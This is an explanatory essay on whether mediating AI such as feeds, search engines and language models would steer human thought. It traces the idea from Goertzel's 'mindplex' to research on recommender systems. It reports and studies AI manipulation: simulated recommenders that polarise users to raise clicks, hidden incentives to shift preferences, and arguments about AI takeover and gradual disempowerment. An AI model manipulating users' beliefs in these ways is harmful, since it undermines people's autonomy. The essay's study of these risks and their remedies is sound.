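# Would AI systems that mediate human communication steer collective thought toward their own goals?

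## The argument and the systems it concerns

Software now determines who sees much of what people write. Social media feeds rank posts, search engines order web pages, and spam filters separate junk from other email. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate more, draft people's messages and summarise the ones they receive. All of these are mediating AI, meaning AI systems that select, order, rewrite, summarise or pass on what people communicate to one another.

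The argument holds that an AI standing between people would come to guide their collective thought toward its own goals, and could do so without forcing anyone. It is older and broader than most research on mediating AI, which looks at particular harms such as the spread of false news. It comes from a small circle of researchers who, from the mid-1990s on, discussed the "global brain", by which they meant all the people on the planet, their computers and the links between them, viewed as a single thinking network.

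Ben Goertzel made the argument in his 2003 essay *Mindplexes*. He was then designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant an AI able to achieve complex goals in many different environments. If such a system ran the databases and mailing lists that people share, and shaped the vocabulary they use there, he argued, it would build its ideas out of theirs. It would also form new ideas that guide what they think and do, "in a way that is motivated by its own goals". The system would not force anyone, but people who wanted to use the same channels as everyone else would have to use what it produced, and so would take part in its patterns whether or not they wanted to.

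### Goertzel's mindplex

A mindplex is a collection of minds that exchange so much information that the collection also becomes a mind, with its own awareness and control over its actions, while each member remains independent. Neither the collective mind nor its members would dominate. Goertzel contrasted this with a human society, where individuals do nearly all the thinking and the group thinks crudely, and with a healthy human mind, where the whole dominates its parts.

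Goertzel first worked out the mechanism for a community of AIs, then applied it to people. The AIs were copies of Novamente, the system he was building, which stored knowledge as a dense web of linked items. An item such as "crazy" got most of its meaning from its links to other items. Sending a thought faithfully from one Novamente to another would therefore require copying the whole mind, because each item would mean little without its neighbours, and those neighbours would mean little without theirs.

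Goertzel's solution was a shared dictionary on a special server. A Novamente that wanted to call something crazy could use the server's definition, look for a different server with a definition it liked better, or spell out what it meant (interesting, unusual, dangerous) in other words from the dictionary. Sooner or later it would have to accept the common meanings as close enough. The system becomes a mindplex when the server is given a mind, with goals and motivations of its own. The members remain free and independent, but the server now edits the language in which they talk. Goertzel expected them to think in that language as well, about as much as people think in words, so the server would continually nudge the community's thoughts.

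This kind of influence is subtler than ranking. A reader who distrusts a ranked list can scroll down to see what came lower, but has no similar way to find the concepts that a vocabulary lacks. In the example, a dissatisfied Novamente can also switch to another server. Goertzel did not say what would follow if members switched easily, though the answer matters a good deal.

He expected the change for people to come in two phases. *The Engineering and Development of Ethics* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014), a chapter of a textbook on building AGI, returned to the idea and listed what AI systems do in each phase. In Phase 1, they improve online databases, guide Google results, forward emails and suggest mailing lists. In Phase 2, they compose documents, edit people's writing, send and receive emails themselves, and set up mailing lists and post to them. They also create new databases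 and teach people how to use them.

Nearly everything on both lists is now ordinary commercial software, but no single AI system runs it all. Separate products from competing companies do the forwarding, ranking and drafting, and the argument is harder to make for many mediators than for one.

In Phase 1, as Goertzel's book describes it, the AI has its own goals, but they are "themselves guided by human goals, statements and actions". The description of Phase 2 omits this qualification, and there the AI simply acts on its own goals. Even the guidance in Phase 1 is less reassuring than it seems, because a program can be guided by human actions without pursuing goals its users would choose for themselves. This could be true of a program that learns from clicks, or one that a company has tuned to sell advertisements.

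Goertzel also thought that the arrangement that alarms critics could turn out well and was worth building on purpose. He granted that serving as part of a greater mind with its own ambitions was "in ways a frightening idea", and he wanted to make sure that such systems had generally positive goals. But he expected life inside a mindplex to be no more oppressive, in itself, than life in an ordinary social group. By 2014 the scheme had become a safety measure. Its two phases appear in a section on ways to bias AGI toward friendliness, on the theory that an AI in close contact with a great many people would learn its ethics from them. IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), a short summary of a similar proposal, goes further and says that the AI would give the global brain a more unified and goal-directed form of thought, and might eventually act as a "global AI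 nanny" that helps society watch its own behaviour.

### How the systems choose what a person sees

The systems in use today were first built to sort information for people who had too little attention to keep up with it, not to guide their thought. Francis Heylighen, a Brussels researcher who founded the Global Brain Group with Goertzel in 1996, wrote in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* that information had become abundant, while a human brain could still attend to no more than a few dozen messages a day.

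A social media feed uses a recommender system, which predicts how a person will respond to each item and selects which items to show. An early method, collaborative filtering, finds people whose past choices resemble yours and offers you what they liked. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen tried a related method on web pages. Whenever one visitor opened two pages within a short interval, their program strengthened the link between those pages or created a new one, and it displayed only the links above a minimum strength. This reorganized the site around its visitors' habits without an editor.

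A modern feed does something similar with far more data. The system first picks hundreds of candidates from all the posts a user might see. For each one, it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it, or keep watching. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, a post with an 8% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. A post with a 3% chance of each scores 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33 and ranks higher, although fewer people would like it. If both weights were 1, the first post would rank higher. No employee picks the posts, but the weights the company sets define the system's objective, which is the quantity a system is trained or set to increase.

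A search engine keeps an index of web pages, finds those that seem to match a query, and ranks them. Early engines matched keywords, so, as Heylighen's FAQ notes, they missed good pages that used other words and ranked worthless pages first if they contained the right ones. Google improved on this early on by counting links from other pages as a sign of worth. Current engines also use records of what earlier searchers clicked on and models that compare meanings. Many now also use a language model to write an answer from some of the pages found, and show it above the list.

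An inbox filter makes the cruder decision of whether a message is junk. It calculates the probability from the message's words and links, the sender's record, and what other recipients did with similar mail. If the probability is above some threshold, the filter moves the message to a folder that few people open. Many services also sort the remaining mail, highlighting some as important and moving some aside as promotions.

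Unlike all three, language models generate text instead of choosing among things that people have already written. A model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to what it has so far, and repeats. The company first trains it to predict text that people wrote and then adjusts it, largely by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters or other models score highly. The model still selects what to include as it generates text. When it condenses a long email thread into three lines, a reader who never opens the thread won't see what it left out. When it offers to finish a sentence, it shows the writer one continuation out of many that would have worked.

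Feeds, search engines and filtered inboxes each serve billions of people, and chatbots, which reached the general public only in late 2022, have been catching up quickly. Feeds are designed to get a response from users, search engines to return useful results, inbox filters to identify junk correctly, and chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. None of these objectives includes what the user believes. If the systems steer belief, they do it as a means to something else or as a by-product, and anyone who argues that they steer belief has to explain which.

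### Six steps

Goertzel never set his argument out as a chain of claims, but it is much easier to test as one.

1. The AI sits in the channel. People reach one another, or one another's writing, through it.
2. It has an objective that is not the user's. This may be a goal of its own, meaning an aim that it pursues across situations and that neither its users nor its owner chose. It may be an owner's goal, which the company or person running the system built into it. Or it may just be a convenient measure, such as time spent.
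3. Changing people serves that objective. The system does better when users come to want or believe something different. A change of this sort that results from what the system showed them is a preference shift.
4. The influence works on individuals. What the system shows, hides or writes really does alter what people think.
5. The effects add up across a population, instead of cancelling out or fading.
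6. Nothing corrects them. Rival systems, users' own choices, outside tests and the law all fail to push back hard enough.

Goertzel focused mostly on the channel and on how a common vocabulary binds a community together. He stipulated that the AI would have its own goals as part of its design. He did not explain why changing people would serve those goals when the AI could simply give them what they asked for. He made one good point about correction, which is that people who leave the system lose touch with everyone who stays.

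An argument with many steps can be weak even when each step looks likely. If someone gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. That figure is a little unfair to the argument, because the consequences depend on which step fails. If showing people things has no effect on what they think, the whole argument fails. If the objective is the owner's, the steering continues, but a company is responsible rather than a machine, which is a much more familiar problem. If the system gains nothing by changing people, it may still change them by accident, but there is no longer any reason to expect movement toward a goal.

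The effect on collective thought also depends on more than the size of the effect on each person. An influence too weak to notice in one person could matter if it pushed a hundred million people in the same direction for years, while strong influences could cancel out if they pushed each person in a different direction.

### Early objections

The global brain researchers argued about lost freedom well before ranked social feeds existed. Paulo Garrido made the bluntest objection in a message that Heylighen forwarded to the group's mailing list. Garrido wrote that if society was an organism with its own brain, people most probably ought to kill it. He argued that society should be a tool that enlarges the power and freedom of individuals, whereas an organism has to limit what its components, in this case people, can do. He allowed one exception, for a system that enlarged the freedom of every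 individual, but he was not sure such a system was possible.

Heylighen replied in the FAQ that good rules increase freedom. Having to drive on one side of the road, for example, restricts drivers very little and makes driving possible. He said an intelligent web would not coerce people because it "only gives advice, which you can take or leave". He also argued that it would have no separate goals to impose, because its goals would be humanity's, just as a market's goal is whatever the public demands. But he conceded that markets produce booms, busts and pollution that nobody asked for, and he thought an international body might occasionally have to change the algorithms.

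The market comparison is the strongest part of Heylighen's reply, and the weakest is his answer to the charge that a learning web would impose the taste of the majority. He wrote that the method only adds links and never takes possibilities away. But by his own description, links that visitors do not reinforce may eventually disappear from the page. And if people can attend to only a few dozen items a day, every item that moves up pushes another out of sight.

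Goertzel answered the fear of absorption differently, writing that few human beings want to serve as neurons in a global brain, but that the worry is "a bit of a paranoid vision" because people are far more complex and flexible than neurons and not suited to the part. That is a fair reply to the picture of humans as identical cells in a hive, but it does not rebut the six steps, which do not require people to be simple. They require only that people respond to what they see in a somewhat predictable way on average, as advertisers have long relied on them to do.

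Some years later Goertzel seemed less comfortable. He and Heylighen discussed the matter again in a conversation that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published in 2011. On freedom, Heylighen said, "you will get as much (or as little) as you want". He gave the example of a search engine, which returns an ordered list that users can scroll through as far as they like, so anyone who takes the first result has chosen not to look further.

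Goertzel answered that nobody has the time to become conscious of everything that influences them. He granted that people's surroundings have always influenced them unconsciously, but said that those surroundings are fairly chaotic. He argued that "we are, in some sense, less free" when the influence comes from a well-organised entity with purposes. He suspected that people might feel just as free as before, but only because their minds are so good at making up a story of freedom.

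Heylighen rejected the contrast. He said that culture is far less chaotic than it looks and that people take nearly all their beliefs from others without noticing. He thought a global brain would improve on this because it could record why it recommended something and let users inspect the reasons. Goertzel pointed out that Google did not want to explain its rankings, since doing so would reveal its formulas. Heylighen largely agreed, and considered commercial secrecy a major obstacle, partly because it made self-serving manipulation hard to detect.

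That concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. His case for freedom depended on users being able to examine the advice and reject it, and he had just accepted that they could not do this on the systems they actually used. Goertzel had also suggested that a society that grew up with the network might produce fewer people who question things, a habit both men had formed before the network was so prominent. Goertzel was unsure of this, and noted that the internet had so far also helped eccentrics find one another.

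In *Digital Maoism* (2006), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to treating the internet as an entity with something to say. He was writing against the enthusiasm for Wikipedia and for sites that collected the output of other sites until no person was answerable for the result. He argued that the internet's value lies in the people it connects, and that treating it as an entity devalues them and makes everybody stupider, because users lower their own standards to make the machine look intelligent. His example was popurls, a site that gathered the picks of sites which themselves gathered links. On 27 May 2006, when an earthquake in Java was leading the regular news, popurls displayed a student's record for eating ice cream at least as prominently as the earthquake. It did not include a promising diabetes treatment announced that week.

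If Lanier is right that there is no one there, the AI has no goals of its own. Yet his example shows a whole population's attention shifting in a direction no one intended, because people were ready to defer to the machine. George Dyson, a historian of technology, took the opposite view in a response published with Lanier's essay. He wrote that a real artificial intelligence would be unfathomable to humans and might look to them as dumb as a television talent show. On that view, stupid output is not evidence for or against an AI steering people. Because the claim fits every possible observation, it cannot help settle the question.

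### Later versions

Writers since 2020 have mostly stopped assuming that the AI mediating communication has goals of its own. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked what happens when AI gets better at changing people's minds on request. His examples were software that analyses an audience, feeds that select the news, chatbots that their makers could retrain to argue for a cause, and programs that coach a human persuader through a conversation. These tools need neither general intelligence nor their own goals. People supply the goals and use the tools on one another, and also on themselves to strengthen beliefs they already hold.

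Kokotajlo thought that progress would probably be slow and that defences would improve too, so he expected people to become worse at reasoning together but did not expect mass insanity. He argued that this would still matter because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice its other problems. His subtitle asked about AI takeover "without AGI or agency", and one reader wondered why a system without goals would want to take anything over. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase had been a mistake. This version of the argument explains how public reasoning could get worse and how whoever controls the platforms could gain an advantage, but it gives no reason to expect thought to drift toward an AI's aims.

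Goertzel moved part of the way in the same direction. In Mindplex (2023), the opening article of an online magazine he helped launch, he wrote that people who do not control their own data and online identity have their minds "constantly influenced and controlled" by whoever does. He named "large corporations with their own financial growth agendas", whose aim is an owner's goal in the terms of the six steps. He has also kept the larger idea. In the later book *The Consciousness Explosion*, he expects early AGI systems, narrower AIs and groups of people to form a global brain together, and expects that network, more than any one machine, to become superintelligent.

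The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) discussed the global brain in lectures in Lisbon in June 2024. She began with the novelist H. G. Wells, who in 1938 hoped that a constantly updated world store of knowledge would make society more peaceful, and contrasted him with his contemporary George Orwell. Her Global Brain Argument holds that many people already are, or will become, parts of a network that joins human and artificial intelligences. Her claim is about what people are, while Goertzel's was mainly about what guides them. This complicates the question of steering. A company that shapes my opinions is an outsider acting on me, but if I am part of the mind that does the shaping, it is unclear whether there is an outsider, or what it would mean to say that the goal was not mine.

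Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. People had to write the songs, pass on the jokes and be persuaded by the arguments, and whatever they could not stand tended to die out. As AI systems take over more of the making and passing on, that check weakens. Ideas can then spread because they do well among machines, or by whatever measure the machines are set to maximise, and culture can move away from what people want. This can happen without a global mind or any AI system that plans it or sets out to persuade people. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to worsen losses in others. Economic power shapes the stories a culture tells, those stories shape politics, and human influence may end up too small to reverse the process.

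Heylighen's old point that culture has always shaped people without their consent applies here. A culture that could function without people would be new. Of the six steps, Kulveit and colleagues' argument barely depends on an objective that rewards changing people, but it depends very heavily on the failure of correction.

These versions should have different observable effects. An AI or an owner with a fixed aim should produce directional bias, a consistent push toward one side of an issue across many texts or search results. Persuasion tools used by many groups should push in many directions, with the best-funded groups pushing hardest. The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe might favour no side and appear only as a widening gap between what circulates and what people say they value, which would be much the hardest of the three effects to detect in an experiment.

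## How a ranking system can gain by changing its users

A recommender system that shows each user whatever that user is most likely to click next gains nothing by changing the user's tastes, because the change would come too late to affect that click. If the company instead sets the system to collect as many clicks as possible over several months, later clicks will depend on what the user's tastes have become, so the system may get more clicks by influencing them. The third step of Goertzel's argument needs a mechanism like this, but he did not supply one.

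### Clicks now and clicks later

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises. A system shows a user one political item per session. The user clicks on 50% of moderate items. The user clicks on only 40% of strident items for the first ten sessions, but seeing them changes the user's tastes, and the rate rises to 70% from the eleventh session on.

If the system maximises the next click, it shows the moderate item, which has a 50% chance of a click, over the strident one, which has a 40% chance. It does the same in every later session, so the user's tastes don't change. Over T sessions, moderate items get 0.5T clicks. Strident items get 4 clicks in the first ten sessions and 0.7 per session after that, or 4 + 0.7(T − 10) in total. The totals are equal at T = 15. Over any longer period strident items get more clicks, and after 100 sessions they have 67 to the moderate items'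 50. A system that maximises total clicks over such a period would therefore favour strident items because of these click rates, whatever the items were about.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that handles trade-offs like this one. A program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually works out a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest value of

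E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. In a feed, the reward might be a click or a minute of viewing. E stands for the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each reward depends on the action and the current state, which also influence the next state.

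In a feed, the action is the item the system shows, and the state describes the user, including their tastes. A recommendation therefore affects the total both through whether the user clicks now and by slightly changing how they respond to everything shown later. Setting γ to 0 removes every term except the first, which gives the next-click system again. In the invented example, if the sessions never end, strident items produce the higher total when 0.4 + 0.3γ¹⁰ is more than 0.5, which requires a γ above roughly 0.896.

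A system can have an incentive to change its users without acting on it. It would first have to learn that showing unpopular items for ten sessions leads to better results later, which requires data on people who kept using it through all ten. The example also leaves out the possibility that users get annoyed and delete the app after a few sessions.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the idea to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that algorithms designed to maximise clicks "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply finding items the user likes, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. A reader quoted the passage in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, called the claim "pretty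 bold and surprising", and asked what evidence there was for it.

In Russell's account, the system gains because users become easier to predict, whereas in the invented example it gains because they come to click more. Predictable users don't necessarily click more, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. But a system that chooses among thousands of items does better when it can predict which ones will appeal to a user.

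The larger difficulty is that he described the algorithms as maximising the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Read literally, this objective covers only the next click, so a system gains nothing by changing the user. For it to gain, either the system must also optimise for later clicks, or some other process must select systems by their later results.

### Selection without planning

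*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in a set of small experiments that retraining and selection can lead a system to gain by changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender could cause such a shift by changing its users' interests. It could also drive away users who are hard to predict, which would raise its accuracy without changing anyone's mind.

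Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the training method gives the program no way to find it. A next-click system's incentive to change its users is normally hidden. The system might well do better with different users, but nothing in its training connects its recommendations with the users it has later.

To find out what might expose such an incentive, the researchers built a game in which a program chooses each round to cooperate or defect, and its score depends partly on its choice in the previous round. Defecting earns it an extra half point in the current round, while cooperating earns it an extra full point in the next. The researchers rewarded the program only for the current round, so it should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

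Then they added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with duplicates of the best-scoring 20% and slightly varies the training settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, though none of them planned for later rounds. A program that had happened to cooperate in the previous round started the current one in a better position, scored higher, and got copied.

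Even without selection, a simple learning program with its discount factor, γ, set to 0 cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its choices, so it mostly saw the rewards of cooperating in rounds that followed cooperation, and it overestimated the value of cooperating. Setting γ to 0 may therefore not produce a system that ignores the future.

Their toy news recommender worked the same way on simulated readers of various types, choosing which kind of article to put at the top. By design, seeing an article raised a type's interest in similar ones, and each type visited more often the better it liked what it saw. The researchers scored the program only on how accurately it predicted clicks. Selection improved the predictions, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and it sped up the change in who was visiting. After a few hundred steps,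 the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra drift appeared only among programs that were more than 60% accurate, so this harm may be limited to better recommenders.

Krueger and colleagues stress that drift was certain to occur in that environment. The experiment shows only that selection can increase it. They did not study a company, but platforms do something fairly similar when they try rival versions of a recommender on separate groups of users and keep the version with the better numbers. A version that has made its users easier to please has an advantage, even though no engineer wanted that and the software did not plan it. This works only if each version keeps the same users long enough for its influence on them to affect its results. A two-day test would probably be too short, but one lasting several months might not be.

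### What simulated recommenders learned

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) looks at systems that do plan ahead. It begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Users' tastes therefore affect the system's results without appearing in its records. Because its recommendations can also change those tastes, the system can gain by changing something it does not explicitly represent.

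Their definition of tampering compares the real system with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect anyone's later tastes. If the two systems recommend different things in at least one situation, the real one is exploiting its influence on users. The test does not depend on intentions, and it would not count a system that changed people by accident.

In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a program made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. There were five types of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of any others. Because research had found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, the researchers assumed that each article from the other side would raise a user's chance of clicking on articles from their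 own side, up to 75%.

The program learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent about the first quarter of the session testing the user with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user had become much keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, so it showed them roughly what they already liked. The strategy carried over to types of user that had not appeared in training.

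This is the opposite of the common worry that feeds show people only what they agree with. During the second quarter, a left-wing user's feed would have seemed to offer a commendable range of political views.

The tampering gained the program very little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The crude rule earned similar rewards, yet the learning program arrived at tampering every time they retrained it. They took this as a reason for concern, since a safer policy was available and the training did not find it. It could also be read more hopefully, because a company that gave up tampering of this kind might lose hardly any clicks. (The crude rule was not entirely innocent, since its random phase polarised some users by chance.)

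*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a non-political example. A listener likes Band A and has never heard Band C, whose fans listen the most. Playing Band B makes people warm to Band C. A recommender that explores thoroughly may discover this and play Band B to increase later listening, which many listeners would welcome.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested something closer to Russell's claim. Their simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain tastes, so a recommender could do better by moving them toward those tastes. The researchers compared a policy that optimized for the next click with one that planned ahead. They scored each policy on engagement, and on how well the same items would have suited the users' original tastes and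 the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random.

| Policy | Engagement | Fit with original tastes | Fit with tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next-click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got far more engagement than any other, using items that users would on average have slightly disliked at the start. The next-click policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. This was a side effect, since the policy had no incentive to change them.

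Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the simulation could hardly have come out otherwise. All these experiments share that limitation. They show that ordinary learning methods will find and use a way of changing people if one exists and helps the system meet its objective, but they cannot show how often such a way exists with real people and real content.

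### Removing the incentive

The penalty in the table is one proposed remedy. Carroll and colleagues rewarded the recommender equally for engagement and for how well its choices suited the user's original tastes and the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. Changing a user's tastes could then lower the recommender's total reward, even if engagement rose.

A real platform cannot observe tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate them from records of what users had seen and chosen, and to predict how they would change under a recommender not yet deployed. The model ranked the policies in the correct order, but it overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-horizon policy, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. An error in this direction would make a new system look better than it was to a company relying on the model to approve it.

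The penalised policy also achieved about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues describe this as "slightly lower engagement", but most companies would not consider a 30% drop slight.

A simpler approach is to shorten the system's horizon so that it ignores rewards that arrive later. This removes most of the incentive to change users, though Krueger and colleagues found that selection can bring it back. A short horizon also favors clickbait, which wins the next click but leaves users disillusioned with the service. A system with a longer horizon would account for that later effect and avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

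Krueger and colleagues proposed a defence against selection called context swapping, which rotates the competing programs among different sets of users. A program that makes its users more receptive therefore soon passes them to a rival. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most settings, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, proposes a more targeted approach, in which the designer marks the user's tastes as off limits and trains the system on an objective that gives no credit for rewards gained by changing them. The system still adapts when tastes change for other reasons. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, this removed the incentive to manipulate readers. It did not make the system safe, because readers' interests in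 that simulation are unstable and a system that ignores its effect on them can still change them a lot. Making the system keep tastes exactly as they are would not help either, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

Another option is to allow influence but limit it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and over a given period. The shift is the difference between the person's preferences and what they would have been under some baseline system. Its size would therefore depend on whether the baseline was a chronological feed, random items or no feed at all.

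### Which changes are legitimate

Most of these remedies assume that someone can tell a bad change from a good one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a form of reinforcement learning in which a person's standards of judgement can change.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob hates them at first, so the system loses 100 points for the first exposure. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points for every later exposure. A system that scores each of Bob's reactions as it occurs and maximizes the total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

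They also proved a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of tastes and a change from the first to the second is permanent. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, every optimal policy will influence the person once the time horizon is long enough. The invented feed meets this condition, because 70% is more than 50%.

Suppose the system instead offers Bob a language course, which he resents for a week and then loves. The numbers could be the same as in the original example, but many people would now approve of the influence. The formula therefore does not determine which changes are acceptable, and somebody has to decide whose judgement counts.

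Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding this and found a serious flaw in each. Judging by the person's tastes at each moment is what reinforcement-learning recommenders do now, and it rewards converting Bob. Judging by the tastes the person ends up with is worse still, because the system can do whatever it likes along the way as long as the person is content at the end. (They think the usual way of training language models on human approval comes close to this.)

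Scoring the system by a person's original tastes stops it from raising its score directly by changing their mind. But if Bob was a conspiracy theorist to begin with, the system will work to keep him one, even if he starts to have doubts. Serving people's original ambitions can also lead them into lives they hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. A system scored by that ambition pushes him to become one, and continues to push him toward poetry even after it detects that he is miserable.

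Another approach is to judge the system by the tastes the person would have developed without it. This rules out helping people become better than they would have been alone, and the system may still have reason to influence them. Forbidding all influence would fix that, but in most of the examples the system could then only do nothing. A system that looks only one step ahead still has the clickbait problem. If one set of values is treated as correct, someone has to choose it, and Derek's case shows that even a fixed standard can lead the system to influence people away from it.

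The remaining option, their own, allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This protects Bob, but it also rules out the language course, because Bob objects to it in the first week.

The problem may still be manageable in practice. Teachers and friends change people's tastes all the time without a theory of when it is allowed, and Carroll and colleagues make a similar point. But friends don't usually earn money from what people click, as companies that run ranking systems often do.

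### What platforms run

YouTube was an early and well-documented case of optimising recommendations over long horizons. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described software that picked candidate videos from a catalogue of millions. A neural network summarised each user's history as a state and updated that state after every event. The system was trained to maximise the sum of rewards, such as clicks and watch time, over the user's whole sequence of interactions, so in principle it had the incentive described above.

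The training method was poorly suited to exploiting an incentive to change users. The system could not experiment freely on viewers, so it learned mostly from records of what other recommenders had done. Because those recommenders made different choices, Chen and colleagues had to correct for the difference. To keep the estimates stable, they left out the part of the correction that accounts for a new policy leading users into different states. The estimates would therefore tend to be wrong about any gain that depends on moving users into new states.

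A second YouTube system estimated each video's long-term value by adding the engagement it would bring now to the discounted value of the state it would leave the user in. *SLATEQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which describes the method, lists "new interests" among the possible effects of watching a video. In a live test, the system achieved significantly more engagement than recommendations based on the immediate response alone. The theory of manipulation would predict this gain, but it could also have occurred if the system had merely stopped showing videos that make people leave.

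Those systems added up rewards over sequences of clicks and views. To account for longer-term effects, Google researchers looked for behaviours that predict whether people will visit more often five months later. They used those behaviours as rewards in a reinforcement-learning recommender and tested it live on a platform that serves billions of people, according to *Minmin Chen*, the Google Research profile page of a researcher who worked on the first YouTube system. Five months is well past the fifteen sessions of the invented example, but the system did not plan that far ahead. It was rewarded for short-term behaviours that predicted later visits, so whether it could gain by changing people's tastes depends on what those behaviours were.

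Recent systems often use the same shortcut, largely because data on who stays with a service are sparse and arrive late. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that rewards a recommendation for what the user does shortly afterwards. One of its signals is a "rabbit hole" measure, based on users moving from one pinned item to the next. The system significantly increased both engagement and retention in a long live test.

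*GenRec* (2026) describes Netflix's ranker, which is built on a language model. Netflix trains it on past viewing but gives more weight to choices that separate reward models associate with long-term satisfaction. The company decided against full reinforcement learning for now because weighting is simpler, cheaper and more stable. A system trained this way learns which single choices tend to precede good outcomes. It does not search for a sequence of choices that would change a viewer's tastes, although it could still drift toward content that changes them.

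The newest designs are generative, meaning they produce a code for the next item much as a language model produces the next word. *PLUM* (2025) reports tests of one in YouTube's production setup. Deng (2025), in *OneRec*, described another that increased watch time by 1.6% on the main feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes adding reinforcement learning, the method Russell warned about. The reward is mainly a score from a model that estimates how much a user will like each item. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that this kind of training aligns the recommender with the existing ranker and does not optimise long-term reward. A system can therefore use reinforcement learning without optimising any further ahead than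 the ranker it imitates.

Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, want to go further. Their music recommender maximises discounted reward over a whole run of recommended tracks. A like earns one point, and listening earns up to a tenth of a point, depending on how much of the track the person hears. They set γ at 0.9, which is just high enough for strident items to win in the invented example, although their steps are single songs and the sum stops when the run ends. They also restored several of the correction terms that Chen and colleagues had dropped. The system can simulate how the listener would respond to a track and to later ones, then pick the track with the best predicted total. This is much closer to the planning that the theory requires. So far they have tested it only on recorded data and simulated responses.

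Cost has held such systems back. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a way to move existing recommenders to reinforcement learning, calls the change costly, risky and resource-intensive. Its method aims at satisfaction within a single session. These are engineering obstacles, and companies have a commercial reason to overcome them.

No published study appears to have shown a deployed recommender learning to change its users because doing so improves its performance on its objective. Every clear demonstration comes from a simulation whose designers built in the opportunity to gain this way. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the industry papers published since then report engagement and retention without testing whether users' preferences changed. Experiments on users can address the separate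 question of whether feeds change people's beliefs at all, without determining what the system learned.

One reason for the gap is that a changed taste looks much like a newly discovered one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with a temporary intervention on a live recommender. The system learned from users' responses and kept showing them a different feed after the intervention ended. If a recommender's estimate of how much someone likes a category is too low, it rarely shows that category and so collects little data to correct the estimate. A temporary boost to the category supplies that data. The person then clicks on more of it, and the platform's records look the same whether or not the interest is new.

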